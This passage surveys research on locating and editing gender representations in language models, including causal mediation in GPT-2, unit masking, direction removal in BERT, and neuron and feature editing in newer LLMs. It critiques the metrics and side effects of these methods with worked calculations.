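Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, did this with GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They define the total effect of the change as

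13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93.

To find which units (single coordinates of the model's internal vectors) produce this effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but set some units at that word to the values they would have had for "man". They tested 169 professions in 17 sentence patterns. In GPT-2 small, changing the most effective 4% of units, about 400 of 10,000, shifted the pronouns as much as changing all of them. More than half of the 400 were in the input table or the first layer.

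Changing the units one at a time had small effects that added up to only 4.0, while changing them all at once had an effect of 112. Vig and colleagues take this as a sign that the units reinforce one another. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because the effects are ratios and ratios multiply. If 40 units each raised the ratio by 10%, their separate effects would add up to 4, but together they would raise it by a factor of 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45.

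The 400 units pass a sufficiency test, but some other 400 might have done nearly as well, as with the random sets of BERT coordinates that could predict grammar. The measure also mixes bias with ordinary knowledge of English. An unbiased model would have a ratio of 1 after "nurse" but should still prefer "he" after "man". If its ratio after "man" were the same 13.1, its total effect would be about 12.

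GPT-2 also has attention heads, which control how much each word draws on the words before it. In sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. Results for BERT were mixed. In its larger version, a few heads stood out under one way of scoring the answers but not another.

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, needed far fewer units. They studied an LSTM with 1,300 units and sentences of the form "The economist … because he". Their method learns which units to overwrite and what to write there:

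new state = (1 − m) × h + m × b,

where h is the old state, m is 1 for the units to overwrite and 0 for the rest, and b holds the new values. Training lowers the probability of the pronoun the model preferred relative to the other one, with a limit on the number of units and a penalty for disturbing other predictions.

Overwriting an average of 5.7 units at the job word flipped the pronoun in 95.8% of cases, and overwriting 3.3 units at every word flipped it in all cases. The model's other predictions changed little, though they changed more when units were overwritten at every word. The test sentences used the same jobs and patterns as the training sentences, so the success rate may be lower for new jobs or patterns.

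These few units can control the pronoun, but they don't necessarily store the gender. Most of the learned values were close to 1 or −1, the limits of what an LSTM unit can hold, whereas Vig and colleagues used values that the model produces. Unit 288 was among the chosen units in all ten runs of the single-word version, yet its learned value was −1.00 for "he" and −0.89 for "she". A unit with nearly the same value for both pronouns can hardly be what distinguishes them. De Cao and colleagues suspect that the units they found trigger a memory of gender that the model stores elsewhere.

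Studies that change a few units mid-sentence and studies that train a new system on edited vectors can both be right, because they test different things. The first kind measures the odds of two pronouns a few words later, when the model has had no chance to adapt to the change. In the second kind, the system can adapt during training, and the outcome may be its error rate on real tweets. Switching a pronoun by changing a few units is therefore no reason to expect that edited vectors will produce a fairer hate speech detector.

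### Removing a gender direction from BERT

In *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations*, Liang, Dufter and Schütze edited a direction instead of units. They used DensRay to find a gender direction in each layer of BERT from occurrences of 23 masculine and 23 feminine words. As BERT processed a sentence, they subtracted each word vector's projection onto that layer's gender direction before passing the vector to the next layer.

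They tested the edit on 320 sentences in which BERT had to fill a blank before "is a professor", "is a dancer" and so on. The bias score is the average gap between the log probabilities of "he" and "she", whichever is larger. In the smaller of two BERT models, removing the direction from all 12 layers had these effects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 1.98 | 0.36 |
| Professor: he, she | 84%, 13% | 53%, 37% |
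| Dancer: he, she | 22%, 72% | 42%, 52% |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Average on a set of language tasks | 70.78 | 70.75 |

A gap of 1.98 means the more likely pronoun is typically about seven times as probable as the other, and a gap of 0.36 means about 1.4 times. The model's general ability hardly changed. In the larger BERT, the gap fell from 1.82 to 0.49, and its average score on the language tasks fell by almost a point.

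Removing one direction per layer clearly changed the model's behaviour. Removing more directions didn't reduce the bias further and harmed the model. But the test measures nearly the same thing the edit changes, since "he" and "she" differ mostly in gender and the edit also applies at the blank itself. The edit should also weaken justified choices, such as "she" before "is a mother", but this would barely affect the average scores. On a single-word WEAT for career and family, the effect size fell only from 0.66 to 0.62.

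When Liang and colleagues edited BERT one layer at a time, layers 7 to 10 mattered most. Vig and colleagues found that the most important units in GPT-2 were in the input table and the first layer. The results probably differ because the edits were made at different word positions. Vig and colleagues changed only the vector of the job word, and that edit has to happen before the model uses the vector to process later words. Liang and colleagues changed every position, including the blank where BERT chooses the pronoun, so an edit in a later layer could still work.

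Editing one attention head at a time gave gaps between 1.0 and 1.4, from which Liang and colleagues conclude that gender information is spread over all the heads. Those gaps are oddly low, because if the unedited model's gap is 1.98, editing any one head would reduce it by at least 0.58. The narrow range is still evidence against one dominant head.

A direction learned from English words carried over only weakly to Chinese in a multilingual BERT. The gap on Chinese sentences fell from 1.39 to 1.22.

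### First names and occupations in newer models

Larger language models have a gender direction too. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, looked for it in four open models from 2024 with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used the ten word pairs from 2016 except Mary–John and averaged each word's vector over 6,000 contexts. The first principal component accounted for 32% to 42% of the variance.

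They checked the direction on 470 first names. In Llama 3.1, a classifier given only a name's projection onto the direction predicted its usual gender with 75.2% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for one given the whole vector. The projection alone gave higher accuracy than the whole vector in two other models and lower accuracy in Mistral (67.8% against 74.0%). The comparison favours the projection, because a classifier with thousands of inputs and about 330 training names easily learns accidental patterns.

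Mentioning that someone was a nurse shifted their name along this direction towards the female side, and mentioning a mostly male job shifted it towards the male side. Names common for both men and women moved most.

The group then had the models predict people's occupations from short biographies. They put each of the 470 names into the same 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations, which comes to 3.55 million prompts per model. Llama correctly identified pastors more often when they had masculine names and dietitians more often when they had feminine ones. In one example, it labelled a writer of religious books for sports fans a pastor when the name was Luis and a journalist when it was Alejandra.

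To relate this behaviour to the vectors, they calculated two correlations for each occupation. The first was between how feminine a name is in US records and how often the model identified the occupation correctly. The second was between the name's projection on the gender direction and the probability of the occupation. Across the 28 occupations, the two sets agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral. However, the projections missed biased behaviour for "nurse" and "journalist", and indicated bias for "physician" and "accountant" where the predictions showed none.

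That is better than most of the correlations for static embeddings, but the researchers didn't edit the direction. A feminine name has a high projection on the gender direction and may also affect the model in other ways, so the models could favour Luis as a pastor without using this direction. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues compared 19 of the older contextual models in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* and found that bias in the vectors and bias in applications do not necessarily correlate.

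### Editing gender neurons and features

Several recent studies edit newer models, usually by changing neurons, the units inside a layer. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) distinguishes "gender neurons" from "general neurons", both of which take part in biased predictions. Editing just two general neurons can destroy all of a model's abilities. Ranking neurons only by their effect on gendered predictions might therefore pick out ones that affect every prediction. The paper's method chooses neurons by both their contribution to the output scores of words and the effect of intervening on them. Editing these neurons reduced bias and preserved the model's abilities.

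Some edits aim at control rather than fairness. You et al. switch off neurons that respond to feminine, masculine or neutral wording, then check whether the model can rewrite a sentence in another form without changing its meaning. Their new dataset has 8,600 sentences for each form. *GRADIEND* (2025) uses a learned gender feature to produce edited versions of BERT and compares how they complete sentences such as "The man worked as a". If edits can push a model towards either gender, it has a usable gender feature, but this doesn't show how much of the model's ordinary bias depends on that feature.

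At the other extreme, *Dual Debiasing* (2025) erased between 304 and 782 dimensions in each of the ten layers it edited. Its method, DAMA-LEACE, is meant to remove stereotypes but keep factual gender, such as the gender of "mother", so it preserved another 12 to 22 dimensions per layer. The edit removed at least 99% of the covariance with the stereotype signal in every layer, but also 57% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender. Bias fell both in predicting words and in resolving pronouns. General performance dropped slightly, and a little more than with an earlier version of the method.

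LEACE needs to remove only one dimension for a simple male–female label, so the number of dimensions removed here, as with INLP, is not a count of gender dimensions. The result shows that a language model can lose several hundred dimensions in each of ten layers and still work nearly as well, so a small drop in general performance is weak evidence that an edit was precise.

### Side effects on other meanings

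General tests can also miss changes to related meanings. Kozlowski and colleagues measured how moving a word along one scale shifts it on others. To see how much their 28 scales have in common, they also projected 301 words onto all of them and ran PCA on the results. Three components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variance, whereas three of 28 unrelated scales would account for about 11%. In all three Gemma models, the first component ran from bad to good. Psychologists have found a similar three-part structure in people's ratings of words since the 1950s.

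With so much shared structure, it is hard to change one scale alone. Suppose the gender direction g and a direction for warmth b have a cosine of 0.5. "Nurse" has a projection of 0.6 on g, which is on the female side, and 0.5 on b. Moving a word along g moves it half as far along b. Taking away the 0.6 of gender therefore also takes away 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of warmth:

| "Nurse" | Gender | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
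| Original vector | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| After subtracting 0.6 g | 0 | 0.2 |
| After subtracting 0.8 (g − 0.5 b) | 0 | 0.5 |

The last row avoids the side effect by moving the word at right angles to the warmth direction. This requires a larger change to the vector, with a length of 0.69 instead of 0.6. Any other meaning that overlaps with the new direction will still shift.

Real overlaps are mostly smaller. At a cosine of 0.3, near the top of the usual range in Gemma 3, the first edit would lower the warmth of "nurse" by 0.18. These side effects appeared even in the Gemma model with 27 billion parameters.

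Whether to protect warmth depends on why the two directions overlap. The cosines between scales in Gemma largely matched the correlations in people's ratings (r = 0.76), so much of the overlap reflects how people use the words. An edit should keep the warmth of "nurse" if the word seems warm because nurses care for patients. But if it seems warm because people associate women with warmth, the edit in the third row of the table preserves part of the stereotype.
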